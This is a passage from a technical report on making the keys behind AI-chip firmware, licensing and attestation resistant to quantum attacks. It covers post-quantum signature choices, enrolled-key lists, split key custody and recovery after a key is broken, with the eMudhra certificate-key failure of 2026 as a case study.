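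LMS suits firmware, since a tree with 1,024 one-time keys would last a manufacturer for decades at two releases a month. Licenses are harder because the largest standard LMS tree allows about 33.5 million signatures, which a regulator signing 23,000 licenses a second would use up in 24 minutes. The regulator could instead gather each second's licenses into a separate hash tree and sign only its root. The LMS tree would then last more than a year, and each license would carry about 480 extra bytes to connect it to the signed root.

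The most likely failure is a staff mistake, such as restoring an old backup of an LMS key, after which the signer may reuse one-time keys. A manufacturer can avoid this by creating several separate trees in different vaults at the start and having the chip accept any of them. Requiring an ML-DSA signature as well adds protection, because an attacker would have to forge both signatures, and neither an LMS bookkeeping error nor a breakthrough against lattices would make both forgeable.

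A hash-based root also needs post-quantum keys beneath it. Like an RSA-4096 root, it adds almost nothing if the intermediate keys remain P-384.

### Separate keys by batch or country

Splitting the fleet into batches, each with its own firmware key, limits how many chips one broken key exposes. With 50 batches and RSA-3072 keys, the superconducting machine would need 29 days to break all the firmware keys, compared with 14 hours if the whole fleet shared one. An attacker whose chips all come from one batch would still need only 14 hours.

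How the manufacturer assigns chips to batches therefore matters as much as the number of batches. Random assignment protects better than assignment by country against a state that wants to unlock the chips it imported. If 100 chips are drawn at random from 50 equal batches, they will come from about 43 different batches on average. With P-384 license keys, the superconducting machine would need nearly three days to break 43 keys, compared with an hour and a half for one key. The trapped-ion machine would need more than 23 years to break all 43.

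Assigning keys to chips at random makes it harder to respond when a key is broken, because the affected chips could be anywhere. If keys were assigned by country, a regulator could concentrate inspections in the country whose chips were affected. The manufacturer also has to sign every release 50 times and make sure each chip gets the right copy and accepts no other batch's key.

### Lists of enrolled chips

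Checking each chip's key against a list of genuine device keys removes the advantage of breaking a root or intermediate key. Falsifying reports from 10,000 chips would then take the superconducting machine about 20 months instead of an hour and a half.

To make the list, the regulator would record the fingerprint of each chip's public key at or soon after manufacture. At 32 bytes per chip, the list for the model fleet would be only 32 megabytes. The list also works for chips already sold, because only the verifier has to change.

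Manufacturers may resist handing over a list that reveals how many chips they sold. The regulator would also have to enroll each AMD chip again after a firmware update, because the chip's keys change with the firmware version.

The power to add chips to the list is a new target, because someone who could add 10,000 false keys wouldn't need to break any genuine ones. The regulator should protect additions with post-quantum signatures and compare the number of new entries with the number of chips the factory made. Publishing one 32-byte fingerprint of the whole list before a CRQC exists would let anyone detect a later change.

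The verifiers would still have to reject duplicates, or an attacker could use one listed key for many machines.

### Hidden keys

Listing fingerprints instead of public keys also prevents an outsider who steals the list from starting to break the keys, since Shor's algorithm needs the public key itself. Babbush and colleagues recommend the same precaution for cryptocurrencies. If the first CRQC is a slow-clock machine, they expect the first remedy to be exposing public keys as little as possible and never reusing them, rather than replacing the whole signature system.

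A chip manufacturer could apply this to firmware by putting the fingerprints of several spare keys in the fuses and keeping the keys' public halves secret. When the first key became too risky, the manufacturer would sign the next release with a spare, and updated chips would stop accepting the old key. An attacker with a slow quantum computer would then have to start again with a key that had just become public.

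This works only if the chip's owner installs the update. A state that wants to run forged firmware can leave the update off its chips and keep attacking the old key, which they still accept. If it has to break a spare key instead, it can read the public half of that key from the new release without installing it, then take as long as it likes to break it. Hidden keys therefore help a data center defend against outsiders but barely slow an attacker who owns the chips.

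The manufacturer would also have to guard public keys as carefully as private ones, which few organizations are used to doing. An attacker who found a copy in a supplier's test file would have a head start of years.

### Keys replaced faster than an attacker can break them

Suppose a regulator replaces its P-384 license key every month. The trapped-ion machine needs about 200 days to break such a key, which will have expired long before then. The superconducting machine needs only an hour and a half, so an attacker would have almost the whole month to forge licenses. If the regulator replaced the key daily, breaking every key would take the superconducting machine about 23 days a year. The machine could also do half of each calculation in advance and break each new key about 45 minutes after the regulator publishes it.

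Expiry is useful only if whoever checks the signature knows that the key has expired. A verifier with an internet connection usually does, but a chip may have no trustworthy clock, and its owner can stop it from receiving notice of a new key. An attacker who breaks an expired key can also backdate a statement to when the key was valid. Inspectors can expose a backdated computing log only if they kept their own copy or fingerprint of the original.

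More importantly, chips and verifiers normally trust a new key only if another key has signed it, as with the one-day key of NVIDIA's verification service. If the signing key is also P-384, the attacker can break it once, in an hour and a half, and then use it to sign a key of their own every month. The regulator could replace the signing key frequently too, but yet another key would have to sign each replacement. The chain ends at a public key in the chip's fuses or the verifier's software, and nobody replaces that key every month.

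Replacing keys frequently therefore helps only if a post-quantum key authorizes each new one. Using an LMS key to authorize a new P-384 key each month would stop the trapped-ion machine but not the superconducting one. If the chip can check a post-quantum signature on each new key, the regulator would do better to use post-quantum signatures for the licenses too.

### Which post-quantum families to trust

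Standardized post-quantum signatures come from only two families, lattices and hash functions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack, discovered with unreleased Claude models, on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-DSA. The attack does not threaten ML-DSA in practice, but it is a reason to be careful about which scheme goes permanently into a chip.

A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy on paper in two dimensions but extremely hard in the more than a thousand dimensions that ML-DSA uses. ML-DSA's lattices are structured, with repeating patterns that keep the keys small. The new attack exploits these patterns, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry.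 Cryptographers had assumed that the patterns gave an attacker no important help.

The attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* measures the size of each structured piece of the lattice. For very large *n*, this is far less than the exponential growth cryptographers expected. But ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and reaches higher security levels by using more pieces, which also increases the attack's exponent. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest version, ML-DSA-44, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. By comparison, Google's circuit breaks a secp256k1 key with about 2²⁶ Toffoli gates. The older attacks on ML-DSA would take much less computation than the new one, but they are also out of reach.

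The attack could improve a great deal without becoming practical. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponent were 16 times the base-2 logarithm of *n*. With *n* at 256, the attack would take 256¹²⁸, or 2¹⁰²⁴, operations. Cutting the multiplier from 16 to 2 would reduce that to 2¹²⁸. Cutting it to 1 would leave 2⁶⁴, which would take about 9 million years at Google's assumed 15 microseconds per operation. But small changes in the exponent greatly change the number of operations, and CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon.

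Experts differ mainly about what this means for the long run. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, argues that these structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and that researchers very often improve the constants that make a new algorithm impractical. Years earlier, he had asked why NIST did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structured lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organizations that use ML-DSA to do nothing for now and to prepare for a change if standards bodies call for one. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, says Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long term but still ranks ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

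Ryan's advice is sound for a server, whose owner can install a different algorithm later, but less useful for a boot ROM, which cannot change. Keys fixed in a chip should therefore include a hash-based one. ML-DSA is a good choice for keys that an update can replace, provided the owner can replace them without an outage, as Hurst recommends. CIRG advises using the highest security level an application can support, which for ML-DSA is ML-DSA-87. It also encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

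Two lattice schemes would not count as such a combination. Ryan notes that FN-DSA, another NIST lattice signature, uses the same type of structure as ML-DSA, so an improved attack might weaken both. HQC, which NIST chose as a backup based on different mathematics, is for encryption and cannot sign messages. Anthropic's other November papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, but NIST has no signature standard that uses unstructured lattices. CIRG wants NIST and other bodies to standardize more public-key schemes from diverse families, even if they are less efficient.

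Other results from 2026 give further reason for caution about newer lattice schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack, which researchers found using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, does not affect any system in production. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive an attack on some structured lattice problems that would run on ordinary computers. It would outperform existing attacks only at astronomically large problem sizes, so it adds to long-term doubts but does not endanger any deployed key.

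None of this is a good reason to stay with RSA or elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with vastly fewer operations.

### Who should hold the keys

Independent keys protect against abuse as well as forgery if different organizations hold them. The manufacturer has to help certify chips, since only it knows which chips it made, and it has to sign firmware because it writes the code. But its government might order it to sign firmware that spies on foreign owners. Requiring a regulator's signature as well would prevent the manufacturer from acting alone, as long as the regulator does not answer to the same government.

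Choosing how many signatures a chip should require is harder when rival states hold the keys. If either state's signature is enough, each can license its own chips without limit. If the chip requires both, each state can stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. Adding a neutral third holder and requiring any two signatures prevents any one holder from blocking a license alone, but the third holder can then side with one state against the other.

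The more signatures a rule requires, the more likely someone is to fail to provide one. Suppose each of five holders has a 2% chance in a given year of being unable or unwilling to sign. If all five must sign, the chance of a blockage is nearly 10% a year. If any three are enough, the chance falls to about one in 13,000. These figures assume that the holders act independently, which allied governments may not. Under the three-signature rule, three allied holders could block the other two or sign anything without them.

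A blocked firmware release usually does less harm than a blocked license. Chips without a new release keep running the old one, including any flaws in it, whereas chips without a new license stop when their allowance runs out. It therefore makes sense to require every holder's signature for firmware and only a majority for licenses. Longer allowances would also leave more time to negotiate if a holder refused to sign, which would halt a data center within days if allowances lasted only a week. But with a six-month allowance, an owner caught breaking the rules could keep computing for up to six months.

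Everyone except the manufacturer also has to trust that the chip counts the signatures. The manufacturer designs the circuit or boot ROM that counts them, so it could add a hidden exception. A rival state would want to examine the design and test randomly chosen chips before relying on its share of the keys.

### The model fleet, redesigned

These choices lead to different designs for chips already in data centers and chips not yet made. The NSA warned in December that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). That warning applies directly to chips with a permanent RSA firmware key. The attestation checks are easier to repair because they happen in the verifier.

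| Governance key | Chips already sold | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Root | P-384, no longer enough without the enrolled-key list | LMS |
| Intermediate | P-384, no longer enough without the enrolled-key list | ML-DSA-87 |
| Device | P-384, on the list | ML-DSA-87, on the list |
| Firmware-signing | RSA-3072, unchanged | LMS from the manufacturer and ML-DSA-87 from the regulator, both required |
| Reference-value | LMS and ML-DSA-87, both required | LMS and ML-DSA-87, both required |
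| License-signing, if adopted | Any two of three holders, checked by firmware | Any two of three holders, checked by hardware |

The license holders are the manufacturer and the regulator, which each have an LMS key, and a neutral body, which has an ML-DSA-87 key. Any two of their signatures therefore include at least one LMS signature. The enrolled-key list needs its own LMS signature and ML-DSA-87 signature, so the redesign adds a job that the original fleet did not have.

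The next table shows how long each attack would take on the superconducting machine. The original fleet uses an RSA-3072 key for firmware and P-384 keys for everything else. The times for the two attacks that hide modified firmware are for the case where permanent code measures the firmware, inspections come at unpredictable times and verifiers reject duplicate identities.

| Attack | Original fleet | Chips already sold, after the changes | New chips |
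|---|---|---|---|
| Run 10,000 chips without licenses | 1.5 hours | 14 hours, with forged firmware | No practical quantum attack known |
| Run unapproved firmware where nobody inspects | 14 hours | 14 hours | No practical quantum attack known |
| Pass off invented chips as genuine | 1.5 hours | No practical quantum attack known | No practical quantum attack known |
| Hide modified firmware on 500 chips | 16 hours | 32 days | No practical quantum attack known |
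| Hide modified firmware on 10,000 chips | 16 hours | 21 months | No practical quantum attack known |

For chips already sold, the changes make deceiving an inspector much slower but hardly affect an owner who faces no inspection. The trapped-ion machine would need about 274 years to break the device keys of 500 chips.

The new chips would also hold up fairly well against a practical attack on ML-DSA. Forged firmware and forged licenses would both still need an LMS signature, although a license holder with its own LMS key could break the neutral body's key and then license chips without anyone else's approval. An attacker who broke an intermediate key could certify chips that don't exist, but the verifier would not find them on the list. To falsify reports, the attacker would have to break the lattice key of every chip involved or extract each key physically. At the $30,000 per chip assumed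 earlier, physical extraction would cost $300 million for 10,000 chips.

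## Detecting forged signatures and replacing broken keys

Checking a signature doesn't show who made it, because an attacker who has recovered the private key can sign exactly as the manufacturer does. Two different signatures on the same message aren't evidence of forgery either, because elliptic-curve signing usually uses a fresh random number each time, so the real signer's signatures also differ. Investigators need other evidence, starting with records of what the real signer signed.

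### What can expose a forgery

A transparency log is a public list of signed statements that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint represents the whole log, so changing an old entry would change the fingerprint. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a million, the operator supplies 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, from which a verifier can recalculate the fingerprint. The manufacturer reads the log and raises an alarm if it finds an entry it didn't sign.

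The log helps only if verifiers reject anything that isn't in it. A forger then has to publish the forgery or fail the check, although the forgery may still work until the manufacturer notices the entry. The operator's signature on the log's fingerprint also has to be post-quantum. Otherwise an attacker could break the operator's key and show one verifier a false version of the log.

Firmware is easy to log because a manufacturer may issue only two releases a month. However, a boot ROM doesn't check the log before it starts the firmware, so the log would help only a verifier. There are far more licenses, but the regulator could log a single fingerprint for all the licenses issued each second, or 86,400 entries a day.

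Counting chip identities can expose forgeries that nobody logged. If verifiers have seen 1,004,000 identities and the manufacturer made only 1,000,000 chips, at least 4,000 are false. But if owners have scrapped or stored 20,000 genuine chips that never attested, a forger can invent 20,000 identities before the total exceeds the number of chips made.

A duplicate identity can also show which kind of key to suspect. If the same public key appears in two cities at once, somebody has probably copied a device key. If one serial number appears with two different public keys, the problem is more likely in the manufacturer's certificate keys or records. Neither sign would expose a smuggler who leaves a stand-in computer at the approved site.

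No legitimate signer uses a decoy key, so any signature made with it is forged. To create one, the manufacturer could hash a secret phrase to choose a point on the elliptic curve and publish that point as the public key of an intermediate certificate. Nobody would have held the private key, so a valid signature would prove that somebody had calculated the key rather than stolen it. In the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft could not establish how the attackers had obtained the key. If the manufacturer published a hash of the phrase in advance, it could later prove how it chose the point.

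A careful attacker who owns a genuine chip can avoid the decoy by checking which intermediate key certified the chip and breaking that key instead. Defenders also learn nothing from the decoy if an attacker breaks it but never uses it.

#### Licenses used offline

A forged license is hardest to detect when the owner uses it offline. The owner doesn't have to log it or show it to a verifier, and the regulator may not know that the data center exists. High electricity use might reveal the site, but it wouldn't show which licenses the chips had accepted.

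If inspectors can reach the chips, they can compare the license numbers recorded in each chip with the regulator's register. When 5% of a site's chips have used forged licenses, checking 60 chips at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one that has. This comparison works for Petrie's firmware design, as long as the owner can't make the chips report false records. The embedded design doesn't need to store old licenses, so designers would have to add a permanent record for inspectors to check.

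### The eMudhra case

In October 2026, browser makers had to block eight certificate keys that anyone could calculate. They belonged to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. Six could certify websites, and two could certify software publishers.

All eight keys used the P-384 curve. A private key on that curve should be a random 384-bit number, and the public key is a fixed point added to itself that many times. eMudhra's private keys were all below 256, and one was 4. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) describes trying each possible number until the result matched the certificate, which recovered all eight keys on a laptop in less than a second. The certificates otherwise looked normal and would have passed every check of their structure.

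eMudhra created the keys at a ceremony on April 30, 2025. It first blamed a faulty script that had produced a second, weaker set of keys with labels similar to those of the proper set, as Markovic (2026) reported in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*. By November the company had a more specific explanation. It had used its own Python script to move keys between hardware security modules, and a bug cut each private key down to a single byte, according to Krčmář, in *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů*.

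The keys were exposed for more than 17 months. During that time Sectigo, another certificate authority, signed certificates for the same eight keys, so browsers could also trust them through Sectigo. On October 17, 2026, a researcher known as Wayne found the flaw while running a check against a shared database of certificate authorities. He signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key and sent the results to the browser makers and eMudhra. He thus proved that the keys were broken without forging a certificate for anyone's website.

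Outsiders have exposed other certificate failures. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes 27 wrongly issued software-signing certificates that an external researcher, not DigiCert's own detection system, reported to the company.

#### How fast the blocks arrived

The times below come from Mozilla's announcement, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (Jackson), and from *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup* (MK).

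| Date in October 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 17, by 19:45 UTC | Chrome blocks the six website keys |
| 17, 22:59 UTC | Firefox finishes blocking the certificates, less than three hours after Mozilla received the report |
| 18 | eMudhra revokes its certificates |
| 19 | Sectigo revokes its own certificates for the keys, and Apple blocks them |
| 20 | Microsoft blocks the certificates, and Mozilla announces the incident and removes eMudhra's root from its shared list |

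Chrome and Firefox could respond quickly because they download lists of blocked certificates without waiting for the user to install an update. Much other software has no such system. Helme notes that tools such as curl, Python and Java normally trust a file of root certificates on disk and check neither revocation nor transparency logs. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026) reports that by October 20, Go and Python's certificate package had fixes but Node.js did not. On a Mac that blocked the keys, the built-in curl program still trusted them. In *eMudhra CA Key Failure Is a Q-Day Rehearsal for Web PKI*, Ivezic (2026) expects that fixing Linux systems, containers and connected devices could take years.

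#### Whether anyone used the keys

According to MK's summary, eMudhra said that none of the eight keys had issued a certificate to a customer and that public transparency logs supported this. The logs are strong evidence for Chrome users, because Chrome requires website certificates to be logged and no certificate from these keys had appeared in them. They are much weaker evidence for other software, because an attacker targeting a program that ignores the logs had no reason to log a forged certificate.

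India's computer emergency team had seen no malicious use of the weak keys by October 21, as Otto (2026) reported in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*. Cloudflare later recorded about 22,000 attempts in a week to open encrypted connections using these keys, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026). In about 160 of them, the name on the certificate didn't match the name the connection asked for. The figures don't show how many attackers there were, and some attempts may have been researchers' tests.

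#### What broke for legitimate users

Removing the root also affected websites whose operators had done nothing wrong. eMudhra estimated that its customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. Mozilla's public record of the incident, *eMudhra*, links to complaints that two Indian government websites would not load, including one for registering small businesses.

eMudhra's initial statement also said that its other intermediate keys were unaffected. In November it revoked eight more, because the same script had exposed their private keys in a computer's memory, according to The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026). These were RSA keys of normal strength, and some had issued certificates that customers were using. By then eMudhra had already announced that it was leaving the website certificate business.

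#### How a quantum break would differ

Wayne could find the weak keys because anyone with a laptop could test them. After a quantum computer breaks a key, the key looks as strong as before, so a researcher without such a computer can't detect the break until somebody uses the key or reveals that it was broken.

eMudhra's customers could move to another certificate authority whose P-384 keys were properly random. After a quantum break, however, every other P-384 key would be about as easy to break as the first, so the replacement would have to be post-quantum. The browsers' block lists would also need post-quantum protection, or an attacker could forge a list that left out the broken keys.

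### Replacing keys in verifiers

Jackson's advice to operators of certificate lists also suits chip verifiers. Software that reliably checks revocation, and rejects a certificate when it can't get an answer, needs no emergency change once the issuer has revoked the certificate. Other software should block the affected intermediate certificates. If it can't, the operator should consider removing the root certificate above them.

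A chip verifier's owner should take these steps:

1. **Save the evidence.** Keep past attestations, with a copy of the enrolled-key list from before the suspected break. Investigators can use the list to find forged identities in old reports.
2. **Block the public key as well as its certificate.** An attacker with the root key could put the same public key in a new certificate. Issuers also make this mistake by accident. In July 2024, eMudhra revoked a customer's certificate because its key was compromised, then issued another with the same key a week later, according to a separate Mozilla record.
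3. **Install a post-quantum root.** The new root can't rely on a signature from the broken one. The manufacturer could deliver it by hand or publish its fingerprint in several places for the verifier's owner to compare.
4. **Keep accepting genuine chips.** The verifier can check them against the enrolled-key list, even after it stops trusting the intermediate key that certified them.

Chrome used a similar approach for eMudhra's remaining root. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates first logged after November 16 but keep trusting those logged earlier. A regulator could likewise accept only chip certificates logged before a suspected break. If the log's timestamps relied on elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker could backdate a forgery, so the regulator would need a copy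 of the log's fingerprint saved before the break.

### Replacing keys in chips

Once an attacker has broken the firmware-signing key, a chip can't tell the manufacturer's repair from a forgery.

A cooperative owner can still install the new firmware safely. The manufacturer publishes the firmware's fingerprint with a post-quantum signature, and the owner checks the file on another computer before loading it. The new firmware can replace a license public key, but it can't change the boot ROM, so the owner also has to control who can load firmware onto the chip.

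#### Spare keys in the fuses

Spare keys can replace a broken firmware key if the spares are post-quantum and the boot ROM can check post-quantum signatures. Each key has its own fuse bit, which the chip can blow to disable that key permanently. The fuses hold only a fingerprint of each key, so a post-quantum key needs no more fuse space than an RSA key. Four 384-bit fingerprints would take 1,536 fuse bits.

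The chip blows a fuse to disable the old key only after it has started firmware signed with a spare. If firmware signed with the first key could disable the spares, an attacker who broke that key could permanently lock out the manufacturer. The boot ROM should therefore disable a key only on a request from firmware signed with a later key, and it should never disable the last key.

An uncooperative owner can refuse the update. Inspectors could install it themselves and then try to start the chip with a harmless test file signed with the old key. If the chip rejects that file but accepts the same file signed with the spare key, the old key no longer works. Inspectors need to visit each chip only once, because the owner can't restore a blown fuse.

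#### When the key is fixed

If the boot ROM accepts only the broken key, there is nothing to switch to. The remaining options depend on the owner:

| Key in the chip | Cooperative owner | Uncooperative owner |
|---|---|---|
| License key stored in firmware | Install an update after checking its fingerprint | Inspect repeatedly if the firmware key is broken |
| Firmware key with a post-quantum spare | Install an update signed with the spare | Inspectors install the update and test the old key once |
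| Firmware key with no spare | Reinstall approved firmware and restrict who can load more | Inspect repeatedly or withdraw the chip |
| License key wired into the circuit | Keep using genuine licenses | Inspect repeatedly or withdraw the chip |

Repeated inspection is a weak substitute for a working key. If a chip's firmware key is broken and can't be replaced, the owner can reload forged firmware as soon as the inspectors leave. The inspectors would have to return at unpredictable times, or seal the machines and watch the equipment that loads firmware. If the owner refuses access, a regulator that can't trust the chip's signatures has no technical way to restore control and can only withdraw the chip.

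### A timeline for the model fleet

Suppose the model fleet still uses its original RSA and elliptic-curve keys, but the regulator has already recorded every device key in a list with post-quantum signatures. The firmware key is fixed in the boot ROM, and the license public key is in the firmware. Owners whom the regulator doesn't trust hold 50,000 of the million chips. Twenty inspection teams can each check 500 chips a day.

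The browsers' response to eMudhra is a guide to the first three days. The later times are assumptions.

| Time since first suspicion | Action |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A verifier receives a validly signed certificate for a device key that isn't on the list |
| Hour 3 | The manufacturer confirms that it never certified that key, and online verifiers block the intermediate key |
| Day 2 | Investigators can't rule out a quantum computer, so they treat all 14 shared keys as broken |
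| Day 3 | Most online verifiers have a post-quantum root and rely on the enrolled-key list |
| Day 14 | Staff have updated the offline verifiers by hand, and cooperative owners have tested new firmware on 1% of their chips |
| Day 21 | Inspectors have finished a first visit to the 50,000 chips, which takes five working days |
| Day 45 | Cooperative owners have updated the other 99% of their 950,000 chips |

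The hour-three block assumes that the manufacturer can confirm the forgery quickly. Browser makers had Wayne's signatures as proof, whereas a certificate missing from the list might only be a clerical error. Investigators should also assume that the other shared keys are broken, because the quantum computer's owner may have broken all 14 long before anyone noticed the first forgery.

Verifiers could identify the fleet's chips again after about two weeks, but the chips' device keys would still be P-384. The superconducting machine could break 16 of those keys a day, or about 720 in 45 days. Verifiers would therefore have to keep looking for duplicates and eventually stop relying on the old device keys.

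Without the list, recovery would take much longer. The block at hour three would make 100,000 genuine chips fail their checks, and by day 2 the regulator could no longer trust any of the fleet's certificates. If the manufacturer had no reliable record of its device keys either, inspectors would have to visit each chip and record its public key. At 10,000 chips a day, this would take 100 working days, or nearly five months.

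The 50,000 chips with uncooperative owners would remain a problem after day 45. Visiting them all once a month would take about a quarter of the inspection teams' working time. Replacing them would cost $1.5 billion at the assumed $30,000 per chip.
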